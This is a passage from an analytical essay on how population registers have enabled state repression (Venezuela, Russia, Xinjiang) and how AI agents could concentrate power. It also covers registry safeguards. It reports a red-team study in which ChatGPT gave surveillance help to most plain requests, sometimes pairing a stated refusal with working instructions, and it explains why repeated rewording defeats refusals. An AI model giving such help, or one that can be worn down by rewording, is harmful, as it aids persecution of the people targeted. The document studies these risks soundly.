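| Only the first or second | +3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) | +1.5 (−2.6 to 5.6) |
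| The third | −3.0 (−5.6 to −0.3) | −9.3 (−13.7 to −4.9) |

All three lists had been online at some point, but Maisanta identified only the signers of the third petition, and only they lost income. This is good evidence that a searchable program did more damage than a list on a website. It is not conclusive, because these signers' earnings had already begun to fall in 2003–04, mostly before the program was in wide use. They had also signed after months of threats, and may have been more visible opponents in other ways.

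Some of the loss came from the public sector, where signers' employment fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth. Hsieh and colleagues also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008. Of the 13% who had changed jobs between 2002 and 2007, about one in ten gave political reasons. That is fewer than 20 people, though others may have been afraid to answer.

The researchers' estimate that the whole economy lost 3.4% of output is much rougher. They multiplied the 5% loss by the 33.7% of people who had signed, then doubled the result, assuming that employers lost as much as workers did when people ended up in unsuitable jobs.

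Maisanta could identify a signer in seconds, but a manager still had to dismiss the person. Rocío San Miguel and two other women lost their contracts with the government's National Border Council after their names appeared on Tascón's list. Caracas Chronicles' *The Tascón List before the IACHR* (2017) reports San Miguel's testimony that the country's vice-president had personally asked her supervisor to dismiss signers, and that the supervisor at first refused. The supervisor later told her by phone that she had signed a petition against the man who paid her salary.

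In *Case of San Miguel Sosa et al. v. Venezuela* (2018), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the three women more than 14 years after they had signed, finding that the state had ended their contracts in reprisal. By June 2024, the court had sent Venezuela four reminders about a deadline that had passed in May 2019, according to its order in *Caso San Miguel Sosa y otras vs. Venezuela* (2024).

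### Russia's military register

Russian officials no longer have to decide case by case whether to punish men who ignore a call-up. For years, officials had to deliver a draft summons in person, and men avoided it by staying away from their registered address. A law passed in April 2023 allowed the army to send summonses through Gosuslugi, the state's online services portal, and made recipients responsible for checking their accounts (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia's lower house backs digital draft notices, legal consequences for evading mobilisation*, 2023). The unified military register behind this system became fully operational in May 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System*, 2025).

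The register draws on data from hospitals, educational institutions and the interior ministry, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) page *Electronic military register*. Employers also supply information. By 2026 they had to deal with enlistment offices only through the register, and companies that broke the rules risked fines of up to 400,000 roubles, according to Acsour's *New Military Registration Rules from 2026* (2026).

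According to the EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, Russian law bars a man from leaving the country from the day an official enters his summons in the register. The law treats the summons as delivered seven days later, whether or not he has read it. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date given in the summons, he may not drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or register as an individual entrepreneur.

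An outdated address protected many Dutch Jews only until the police obtained a new one, but it does not protect a summoned man from a ban on leaving the country. Border guards can see the summons in their system, and he identifies himself to them when he tries to leave. The ban starts a week before he legally counts as informed, so he may first learn of the ban at the airport.

iStories (2025) reported one of the first such cases in September. The border guards told the man that the ban was in their database, that they could not lift it, and that they had not seen one from the new system before. To have it lifted, he could appeal against the summons and the ban, or go to the enlistment office that was trying to draft him. By law the restriction applies only to men aged 18 to 30 who are liable for conscription and have no deferment or exemption, but a border guard who sees an error cannot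 correct it.

The Russian army used only electronic summonses in four regions, including Moscow, during its autumn 2025 call-up of 135,000 men, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The New Times' *In Russia, mass blocking of foreign travel* (2025) cites a report by the Russian news channel Baza that the authorities were blocking foreign travel on a large scale by October.

The other penalties did not work nearly as well. In Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025), a man who had received a notice of restrictions said at the end of December that he could still take out loans. The lawyer Artem Klyga explained that nobody had written the rules for activating these bans. Enforcing them required banks, the property registry and the traffic police to act on the military's data, as the border service already did.

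Reports from 2026 mainly concern the exit ban. In March, Russians who had missed an appointment at an enlistment office were receiving automatic notices of the ban, according to Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons*. The article appeared on a Ukrainian government-linked site and relayed reporting from The Moscow Times. The bans on loans and driving may have started working since December, but the available reports do not confirm this.

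### Xinjiang's suspect lists

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, used a computer system to produce new suspects every day, whereas officials in Slovenia, Venezuela and Russia started with a defined group of people. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, including, by credible estimates, up to a million people in "political education" camps. The police system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), combines data on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate.

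Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* reports that the platform receives data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Officials add more during home visits, including a person's height, blood type, car colour and bank account, and link it all to the person's national identity number.

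Most of the flags seem to come from simple conditional rules. For example, if the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner, an official receives an instruction to investigate. Other triggers include unusually high electricity use, a phone that has dropped off the network, a long stay abroad, and a relative who has acquired a new phone number. The app shows no sign of the sophistication that the authorities advertise, though Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may use more advanced methods.

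Party officials also sent confidential bulletins about the platform to local leaders, and journalists published several leaked ones in 2019. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) shows how a search could start. The platform found 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya. It narrowed them down to 40,557 who also had "harmful tags", such as a connection to an unauthorised imam or a relative who had not returned from abroad. Local officials had to check these people one by one and report within three days. They were to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion into "concentrated training", so someone could lose their freedom because an official had not cleared them in time.

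The committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
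| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials had locked up 16,389 people, two thirds of those flagged, by the last day of the same week. The table has no category for people whom officials checked and let go. Some of the 419 may have been cleared, but the bulletin does not record it.

Detention rates varied widely between prefectures. Officials detained about 92% of the people flagged in Hotan but only about 32% in Kizilsu. These percentages are approximate, because the four prefectures' figures add up to 200 more than the stated total. The platform may also have flagged different kinds of people in each place. Even so, a gap this large suggests that local officials still had considerable discretion, or differed in zeal.

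The bulletin lists the problems officials encountered. Some people had moved, some phones were registered under false names, and some people were using dead people's documents. Officials also found civil servants and university students "difficult to handle". The committee treated bad data as a sign of danger. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to search for them where they came from and where they had gone.

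Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents. The app assigned the officials tasks and scored their performance, and those who performed poorly could themselves be suspected of disloyalty. One official said colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

Residents had no formal way to see or challenge the data the platform held on them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in detention and could move freely for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. The police told him they updated the list every day and advised him to stay at home.

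### What AI agents could take over

Changing the records was the easiest step even without AI. Slovenia erased more than 25,000 people in 1992, and the Social Security Administration marked 6,231 as dead within days. AI agents would make more difference to the surrounding work, such as choosing the people, writing the code, answering letters and handling appeals. The agency published an AI strategy in September 2025 and has since asked companies how it could use agents more widely, according to FedScoop's *Social Security Administration* page. Agents have legitimate uses there, such as finding living people whom staff have recorded as dead by mistake. But DHS needed somebody like Schofield, who understood the database, to work out how to mark 2.7 million people as dead, and an agent with permission to edit the files could supply much of that expertise.

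Maisanta's users looked up one identity number at a time. An AI agent could check every payroll, contract and benefit application against such a list and prepare a plausible reason for each refusal or dismissal. Reprisals would be harder to prove. San Miguel could testify that a supervisor hesitated and later admitted the real reason. A worker who received a well-written letter about budget cuts might have no evidence to give a court.

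In Russia, AI agents could help programmers connect the military register to banks and the property registry, but the government would still have to decide how the bans take effect. Automated passport gates could replace some border guards, but a closed gate only stops people if the rest of the border is guarded.

The Xinjiang platform depended most on human labour, so AI agents could save the most there. If each of the 40,557 checks on Kuai Ya users took an official two hours, finishing them in three days would have required about 2,700 officials working ten hours a day. If agents halved that time by reading the files, comparing explanations with location data, making the telephone calls and completing the forms, about 1,350 officials would be enough. Agents could also trace many of the people who had moved, using the methods that make record linkage cheaper elsewhere. They would help less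 with someone using a dead man's papers, since an official has to see the person to know who is holding the card.

Searching a house, seizing a phone and detaining a person still require people to carry them out. To lock up 16,389 people in a week, the authorities needed officers to fetch them, vehicles to move them and guards to keep them in the camps.

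## Effects on the concentration of power

Detaining thousands of people a week in Xinjiang took a large workforce, and most repression on that scale has needed one. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, roughly one for every 60 residents. A ruler who depends on so many people has to keep them willing. Some researchers fear that AI will remove this limit and lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a state or society that others can no longer check. Applied to state records, their argument has four steps:

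1. Large-scale repression has needed many clerks, analysts and police officers.
2. Some of them worked slowly, warned the victims or refused to take part, and this sometimes saved people.
3. AI can do much of the clerical and analytical work.
4. Fewer people therefore have to agree, and a small group can identify its opponents before they organise.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the same jobs would make that cooperation unnecessary. The three researchers worry most about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. They concentrate on military force, cyberattacks and strategy, and population records play little part in their scenarios.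 Still, an agent that searches tax and benefit files and answers only to the head of government would be a modest example of a system loyal to one leader.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats can be only as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. A capable enough system could read a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. Amodei also worries that in democracies, a handful of people running such tools might get around the safeguards that keep the security services from turning on the public.

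The essay's examples are private messages and recorded speech, and it doesn't discuss population registers, but the police could usefully combine the two kinds of data. Messages can reveal what people think, and once the police know who wrote them, a register can supply the writers' addresses.

### How often officials refused

Some officials protected people. Leif Konstad gave away Norway's refugee register before the German police came for it, and a leak gave most of Denmark's Jews time to escape. But such cases are rare in the best-documented registration, the Dutch one of 1941. Tammes studied the returns of 526 municipalities and found no sabotage. If those municipalities were a random sample, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of municipalities sabotaged the registration.

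The true figure could be higher, because both Lentz's inspectorate and a later historian might have missed skilful sabotage of the forms. More clerks might also have resisted if they had known in early 1941 that the forms would help the Germans murder people.

Refusal by senior statisticians also seems to have been a weak check, since Seltzer and Anderson found that career opportunism and professional zeal motivated them more than ideology or fear. These statisticians included Lentz, the American census officials Capt and Dedrick, and Richard Korherr, the statistician of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. All were well regarded in their profession. Seltzer and Anderson compare them to German medical scientists who did not fully share the Nazis' racism but taught racial hygiene because they welcomed the chance to turn their research into policy.

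Motive affects how an official behaves when nobody is watching. An official who acts out of fear has a reason to work slowly and may stop when the threat ends, while one who is proud of the system tries to improve it, as Lentz did when he kept looking for Jews who had not registered.

Seltzer and Anderson warn that their cases may not be representative. They looked at known misuses, so an official who quietly prevented one would not appear. They also looked at people at or near the top of their agencies, who may be more ambitious than the clerks below them. Even these officials' motives are disputed. Seltzer and Anderson fault René Carmille, who ran France's wartime statistical service, for proposing new data collection, but he also joined the resistance and died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945.

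### Why one warning can be enough

AI may take away more than the rarity of refusal suggests, because the clerks it replaces could also have warned the victims. A government can usually replace a clerk who refuses, and if ten clerks out of 1,000 walk out, the others can finish the job slightly later. But nobody can withdraw a warning, even if only one of the 1,000 gives it.

Suppose each person who knows about a planned round-up has a small chance, *p*, of warning the victims, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance that the plan stays secret is:

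chance of secrecy = (1 − p)^n

| People who know | Secrecy if each has a 1% chance of warning | Secrecy if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Even if 99 in 100 officials would keep quiet, a secret known to 1,000 of them will almost certainly get out. If AI reduces the number who know to ten, the secret will probably be kept. In practice the difference is smaller, because colleagues influence one another and an office full of loyal party members may have nobody who would talk. A leak also protects people only if they hear about it, believe it and have somewhere to go. Still, the chance of a leak seems the best reason to think that a large staff protects people, and it is compatible with Seltzer and Anderson's finding that the people in charge were often enthusiastic.

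People inside an agency can also give evidence later. Much of what is known about the plan to mark 2.7 million people as dead in the Social Security files comes from Jeremiah Schofield, who listened to a phone call about it. If an AI agent had done the work, there might have been no such witness. The AI's logs could have provided the same evidence, but only if someone outside the agency had access to them.

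### The work AI can take over

Many delays in the historical cases came from the volume of paperwork rather than from officials' consciences. Copying the Dutch registration forms took months because there were so many of them, and South Africa's pass bureau never caught up with its backlog. Even when every clerk worked as hard as possible, these delays gave people time to hide or made it harder for officials to use the files against them. Language models could clear such backlogs quickly, so it is fairly safe to say that AI can do much of the office work, although agents still make mistakes when they combine several databases.

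It is less clear how far replacing office staff with AI would reduce the total number of people needed. In a hypothetical operation with 1,000 office staff and 4,000 police officers, replacing 95% of the office staff would cut the total by only 19%, from 5,000 to 4,050, so the government would still need thousands of people to cooperate.

However, the police can receive their orders on the morning of the operation, while the office staff may work on the lists for months. In the same example, the number of people who know about the plan well in advance falls from 1,000 to 50. If each has a 1% chance of warning the victims, the chance that the plan stays secret rises from almost zero to about 60%. AI may therefore do more to help a government surprise people than to help it manage without a police force.

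People can also keep a job without having much influence over its results. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments, police forces or armies. One is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to recommend people in Gaza as targets and which had an error rate of about 10%. The army said that analysts checked each recommendation, but according to investigative reports cited in the paper, they spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only whether the target was male. Although such an operation formally needs every analyst's agreement, an analyst with 20 seconds has almost no chance to find a reason to disagree.

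### Finding opponents before they organise

Better information can also reduce the number of police officers needed to suppress a protest movement. Suppose a movement has 50,000 active members, 500 of whom organise it, and a team of four officers can make two arrests a day. Arresting all the members in one day would take 100,000 officers. Arresting only the organisers would take 1,000, which even a fairly small government could probably find.

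This saving depends on an accurate list. If the country has ten million adults, and a system finds 80% of the organisers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, its list will have 400 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Arresting them all in a day would take about 20,800 officers. To make the arrests with 2,000 officers, the government would need a system that wrongly flagged no more than about six people in 100,000.

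The Moscow metro is a small-scale example of this kind of search. The city introduced a facial-recognition payment system called Sfera, which it presented as an easier way to pay fares. The system also draws on public-service, local-government and passport databases. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts security and law-enforcement work from its restrictions, so police could use the payment system this way without breaking that law.

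Those arrests show that the police could find known protesters, but not that the system could identify people who had never protested, which is what Amodei fears. The number of protests the arrests prevented is also unknown.

Two statistical studies of China provide broader evidence, though both predate current language models. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county introduced one, its government arrested more political activists, spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone reasonably content, whereas one who can identify opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

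In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied when Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology, and found that unrest led to more purchases and that more purchases led to less unrest afterwards. A simple comparison could mislead because governments that buy cameras may also hire more police, so the researchers used the weather, which affects how readily people gather outdoors. Weather that usually encouraged protest had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

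Both studies support the claim that surveillance helps a government act against opponents early. The evidence that surveillance lets it do so with fewer people is weaker, because Xu found that spending on public security rose. Some of that money may have paid for equipment, but nothing in the result suggests that local rulers had become less dependent on their police. China's government was also firmly in control before it bought these systems, so the studies can't show whether the technology would help a small group take over a state.

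### Police, errors and courts

A list is of little use to a government whose police won't act on it, as the Germans found in France in the autumn of 1942. The AI systems now used to search records don't change this. A small group that controlled the data but not the police could cause a great deal of harm by cancelling people's documents or freezing their accounts, neither of which requires arrests. But it would probably struggle to hold power against a large crowd.

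Amodei responds that armed drones could eventually replace soldiers and police, so one person or a handful could give orders without needing anyone else to carry them out. That would make the argument much stronger, but the records would be a minor part of it.

Bad data are also a problem for rulers. Sania and colleagues note that American police databases are often out of date or wrong. Fear can make the data worse, because people who expect punishment hide their opinions, so their messages contain less for an AI system to learn from. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang trained AI systems on Chinese censorship data and found that they became less accurate when more censorship and repression had come before.

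This could lead a ruler to arrest harmless people while missing a real conspiracy. Administrative records are less vulnerable because an employer or an address is harder to hide than an opinion. Errors also don't necessarily protect people. A government that wants to frighten the whole population may accept a list that is half wrong, because people have more reason to stay at home if they know that the innocent are also at risk.

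Unifying state data doesn't by itself concentrate power. Denmark and Finland have run censuses from linked registers for decades and are still democracies. Courts and elections can stop a government that still obeys them, and American judges have blocked some data transfers between agencies, although the Supreme Court allowed the expanded citizenship checks to continue. But unified data gives more power to whoever gains control of the government, and this matters most when the people who would normally restrain that person have already been weakened or replaced.

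Testing can also reveal bias in these systems. When Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, its system for detecting welfare fraud, developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. The city abandoned it after a series of audits. Of the six systems, SlimmeCheck was the only one that officials had formally dismantled, and its technical details were the most openly available. This is encouraging for local governments that publish their tests, but the police and military systems were all much less open.

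Sania and colleagues expected the dangerous features of these systems to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both. They looked only for features that help authoritarian practices, and left features that restrain those practices for later work. Their comparison therefore shows that a democracy can build such systems, but not that it is as likely as an autocracy to abuse them.

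Spreading control among many organisations doesn't always prevent abuse. The American company Flock Safety supplies number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data their cameras collect. Officers have to record a reason for searching the system, but the reason is often too vague to audit. Informal arrangements also let federal agencies get data that state law would otherwise keep from them. Divided ownership prevents any one person from ordering an abusive search of all the data, but it also means no one person can stop the abuses that occur.

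States have also murdered hundreds of thousands of people without good records, so a persecutor doesn't need AI. But many of those killings relied on willing neighbours and local police. A small group that most people oppose can't count on such help, so it would gain more from files that strangers could use to identify victims. This makes the history of killing without lists weaker evidence against the power-concentration argument.

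### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies could become a new check on government power, because a government that replaces its clerks with a company's model must accept the company's terms or find another model. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested this. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

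In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and two days later Anthropic refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

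Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the Pentagon could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

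On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

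In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Anthropic has so far kept its terms, but the Pentagon can still use a different model. The refusal has therefore limited what the department can do with Claude, but not necessarily what it can do with AI. Anthropic's ban would also have had gaps. The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans", read literally, leaves out foreigners, who have been the main targets of the American searches for people to deport. The contract was also with the military, while civilian agencies hold the tax, benefit and immigration files.

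The Pentagon's "any lawful use" position has a reasonable basis. Elected officials and the laws they pass are supposed to decide what a government may do, and a company that can overrule them is hard to hold to account. But the standard offers little protection when the law itself permits abuse. In 1942, Congress made it lawful to hand over individual census records. Amodei points out that recording every conversation in American public places would probably be constitutional even now. The main obstacle used to be that nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI can.

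Hegseth's instruction applied to AI contracts generally, so other suppliers face the same demand. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that a technology trade association said it was concerned about the September ruling. Expressing concern does not commit any company to refusing, and other companies have now seen what can happen to one that refuses. The government needs only one willing supplier. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers without needing anyone's permission at the time of use.

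### Whether models refuse surveillance work

Companies can also train a model to refuse certain requests, whatever the contract allows. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how well this works by making 110 requests for help with surveillance through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and half used techniques meant to get around the model's safeguards. They covered tasks such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing facial-recognition code.

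ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%), so someone who wanted such help often needed no special technique. Some answers stated a refusal but still combined a short ethical warning with detailed instructions or working code. The manual review of every answer in Hussain's study was more likely to catch this than a program that looks only for refusals.

The 60% figure applies only to this set of requests and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The study developed its requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT, and some could have been ordinary technical questions, such as how to build a facial-recognition system with several cameras. Newer models may refuse more often. None of the tests gave the model access to a population register and told it to find members of a minority.

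Even a model that refuses most of the time may not stop a determined user. If it refuses 90% of requests and each rewording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting an answer. The attempts won't be independent, since a model that rejects one version of a request is likely to reject a similar one. But an official can try many versions in a day and needs only one to work.

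The company can sometimes notice such a user and cut off access. Hussain cites a case from February 2025 in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned accounts that it linked to China. Their users had been debugging code for a tool that looked for posts about human rights demonstrations to inform the Chinese authorities. A company can do this only while the model runs on computers it monitors. If a government runs the model inside its own classified network, the company may never see the requests.

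### Who controls a refusal

Clerks may decide differently about whether to warn someone, so a large staff makes a warning likely. Copies of one AI model mostly behave alike because they share the same training, so if the model goes along with a plan to misuse the registry, running a thousand copies makes a warning no more likely than running one.

A company could also protect potential victims by training its model to refuse reliably. This would be like having an office in which every clerk refuses, whereas far fewer did in the Dutch town halls. But the check would then depend on a handful of executives instead of a large staff. They could remove the refusal in the next version, under government pressure or for a contract, and might not tell users. Amodei, who runs an AI company, includes such companies among the possible abusers of AI and says that this is awkward for him to do.

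The majority on the Washington court treated Anthropic's ability to change what Claude will do as a security risk. That ability might also be the only remaining obstacle to a government search of someone's records. But a company could also use it to obstruct a lawful operation for bad reasons or on behalf of another government.

Regardless of who controls the model's rules, the model also has to detect when they apply. A request for the names and addresses of everyone who was born abroad and claims a housing benefit could be part of a fraud check or the first stage of a mass expulsion. The official making the request can leave out the purpose, give a false one, or divide the work so that each request looks routine. Many of the Dutch clerks who typed lists for the German police probably had the same difficulty, since they were asked only for an alphabetical list with exact addresses.

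## Registry designs that limit abuse

If neither a clerk nor an AI model can tell what a list is for, it is safer to limit which lists anyone can make. Seltzer and Anderson sort the safeguards into five kinds. Substantive safeguards keep sensitive information out of the files, and technical ones make it less precise. Organisational safeguards divide control over the files, legal ones forbid certain uses, and ethical ones are the standards that statisticians set for themselves. Few of these safeguards are absolute. They mostly make misuse more expensive or politically riskier, and a persecutor who goes ahead anyway may find fewer people.

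### Leaving out sensitive entries

Soon after the Second World War, the Netherlands removed religion from both its census and its population register. France went further in 1978 with a data protection law that generally forbade storing a person's racial origin, political or religious opinions, or trade union membership on a computer without that person's consent. An occupier who took over such files would first have to collect the missing information, as the Germans did in 1941.

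The main drawback of leaving race and ethnicity out of registries is that discrimination becomes harder to prove. In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not classify people by race or ethnic origin, though they could use facts such as birthplace. French researchers therefore ask about parents' birthplaces, or send employers matching job applications under different names. These studies find discrimination, but questions about birthplace miss families who have lived in France for three generations. A voluntary, anonymous survey could supply much of the missing data without recording ethnicity in everyone's file.

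Removing data from one register does not remove copies held elsewhere. Dutch municipalities stopped recording the second nationality of Dutch citizens in 2014, but in 2018 the tax authority still had this information on about 1.4 million people. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully when it checked claims for childcare benefit. The population register still shows where people's parents were born, which would help an occupier find families from Turkey or Morocco, though not Jews.

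Leaving information out of a register limits abuse. AI weakens this safeguard because models can infer some of what is missing, but a register that omits the information is still safer than one that includes it.

### Samples and deliberate errors

Statistical offices need totals and usually don't need data on each person. If an office questions a random 5% of the population, it can list only about 5% of any group. The sample may still produce usable mesodata, which are counts for small areas. On a city block with 40 members of the group, the sample would include about two, and the resulting estimate would typically be off by about 28 people. In a district with 400 members, the typical error would be about 87, which is accurate enough to decide where to send patrols. Seltzer and Anderson consider ordinary household surveys safer in this respect, because they interview clusters of households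 in a limited number of places.

An office can also deliberately make its data less exact by swapping answers between records, changing some values at random, or merging detailed categories into broad ones. This makes honest researchers' results less accurate too. Sampling remains a strong protection against AI because no model can recover an answer that nobody collected, but a model might detect a swapped answer that contradicts the rest of a record.

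Neither method suits a population register. A pension office has to cover everyone and cannot work with false birth dates.

### Keeping files apart

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data center that would preserve and combine statistical records from many American agencies. At congressional hearings the following year, critics warned that it would become a file on every citizen, and the government dropped the plan by the end of the decade. The agencies kept separate computers, but they could still exchange tapes, so they could compare records without a data center. In 1977 federal officials began comparing welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly.

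France had a similar dispute over a project called SAFARI. Its statistical office, INSEE, planned to computerise the national register of persons and make one identity number usable across government files. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported the plan under a headline meaning "Safari, or the hunt for the French". The government stopped the linking and appointed a commission, whose work led to the 1978 law and an independent data protection authority, the CNIL. France still uses the identity number for social security.

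West Germany planned a census for 1983 under a disputed law that allowed town halls to correct their population registers from the answers, so people would have been giving the same information to statisticians and administrators. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that part of the law. It reasoned that people who do not know what the authorities know about them may stop using their rights, for example by staying away from a political meeting. The court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which means that people can in principle decide how others use their data. The government held the census in 1987 under stricter rules.

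Hungary's Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to identity numbers. Since 1974 every Hungarian had received a universal number at birth, which officials could use to link files on work, health and education. The court abolished the number in 1991 (Foldes and Pinter, *Universal ID numbers in three Visegrad countries*). The judges held that the state may not collect data without a defined purpose. They also held that administrative efficiency could not justify such a serious restriction of privacy, because nobody had shown that an efficient administration needed a universal number.

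The government had until the end of 1995 to replace the number. It tried to extend the deadline by four years, but the court refused. Since 1996 Hungarians have had one number for tax, another for health care, and a third for a group of registers that includes addresses, elections and criminal records. When offices that used different numbers needed to exchange data about someone, they used a temporary code. In 1997 the government proposed a network to connect the registries, arguing that the social security system had lost track of 637,000 people. The data protection commissioner opposed it, and after a change of government nobody built it.

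The third number was the old universal number under a new name, with narrower permitted uses. The police, the courts and the military register could all use it, so the reform separated the police from the health service more effectively than from the address register.

Germany has since partly reversed its own separation. In 2008 the government began giving residents an identification number for tax purposes only. A law passed in 2021 allows about fifty registers, including the population registers, to use the same number, so that people do not have to bring the same certificate to several offices. As safeguards, intermediary offices check transfers between different areas of government, and residents are supposed to be able to see the transfers online. But the restriction to tax lasted only 13 years, and a future government that wants to combine files will already have a common number.

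The Netherlands deliberately keeps its population register decentralised, according to Seltzer and Anderson. But it was also decentralised in 1941, when the German police ordered each municipality to send a list. Separate files protect better against a single dishonest official, who may have access to only one of them. AI weakens the protection they offer against a government, because software can match a person's records without a shared ID number and search several databases at once.

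### Laws and professional codes

Courts and statutes enforce most of these separations. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that confidentiality laws appear to work well in normal times, but that governments repeal or ignore them in a crisis. The US Congress set census confidentiality aside in 1942, and the Privacy Act contains exceptions broad enough to allow many new uses.

Constitutional rulings are harder to undo, but they depend on institutions that a government can also change. In about 2007, Foldes and Pinter thought Hungary's division of the universal number was irreversible, partly because the data protection commissioner would oppose any change. At the start of 2012, a new government abolished the commissioner's office and ended his term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this was illegal, but that did not bring the office back.

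The International Statistical Institute adopted an ethical code in 1985, and the UN Statistical Commission adopted a set of principles in 1994, but neither is enforceable. Roger Jowell, who chaired the committee that wrote the institute's code, thought its most important use was to educate statisticians. Seltzer and Anderson add that people can unite around a code during a national panic. A code would probably have done little to restrain Lentz, whose motto was already about service. When AI does the work, the supplier's terms of use serve some of the same purpose, but a government can choose another supplier.

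### Logs that citizens can read

Estonia's government databases are separate but exchange data through a shared system called X-Road. An unusual safeguard called the Data Tracker lets residents log in to the state portal and see which agencies have looked at their records. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the owner of each database has to build its own connection to the tool.

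A log that shows residents who has looked up their records works well against an official who looks up many people out of curiosity or for money. Suppose 1% of residents read their log and complain about an entry they cannot explain. An official who looks up one person has a 1% chance of getting caught this way, but one who looks up 300 people has a 95% chance. To catch someone who looks up only a former partner, inspectors would also have to check the log themselves.

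The tracker has been available since 2017, but joining is voluntary and it covers only 22 databases. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, credits it with exposing several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service.

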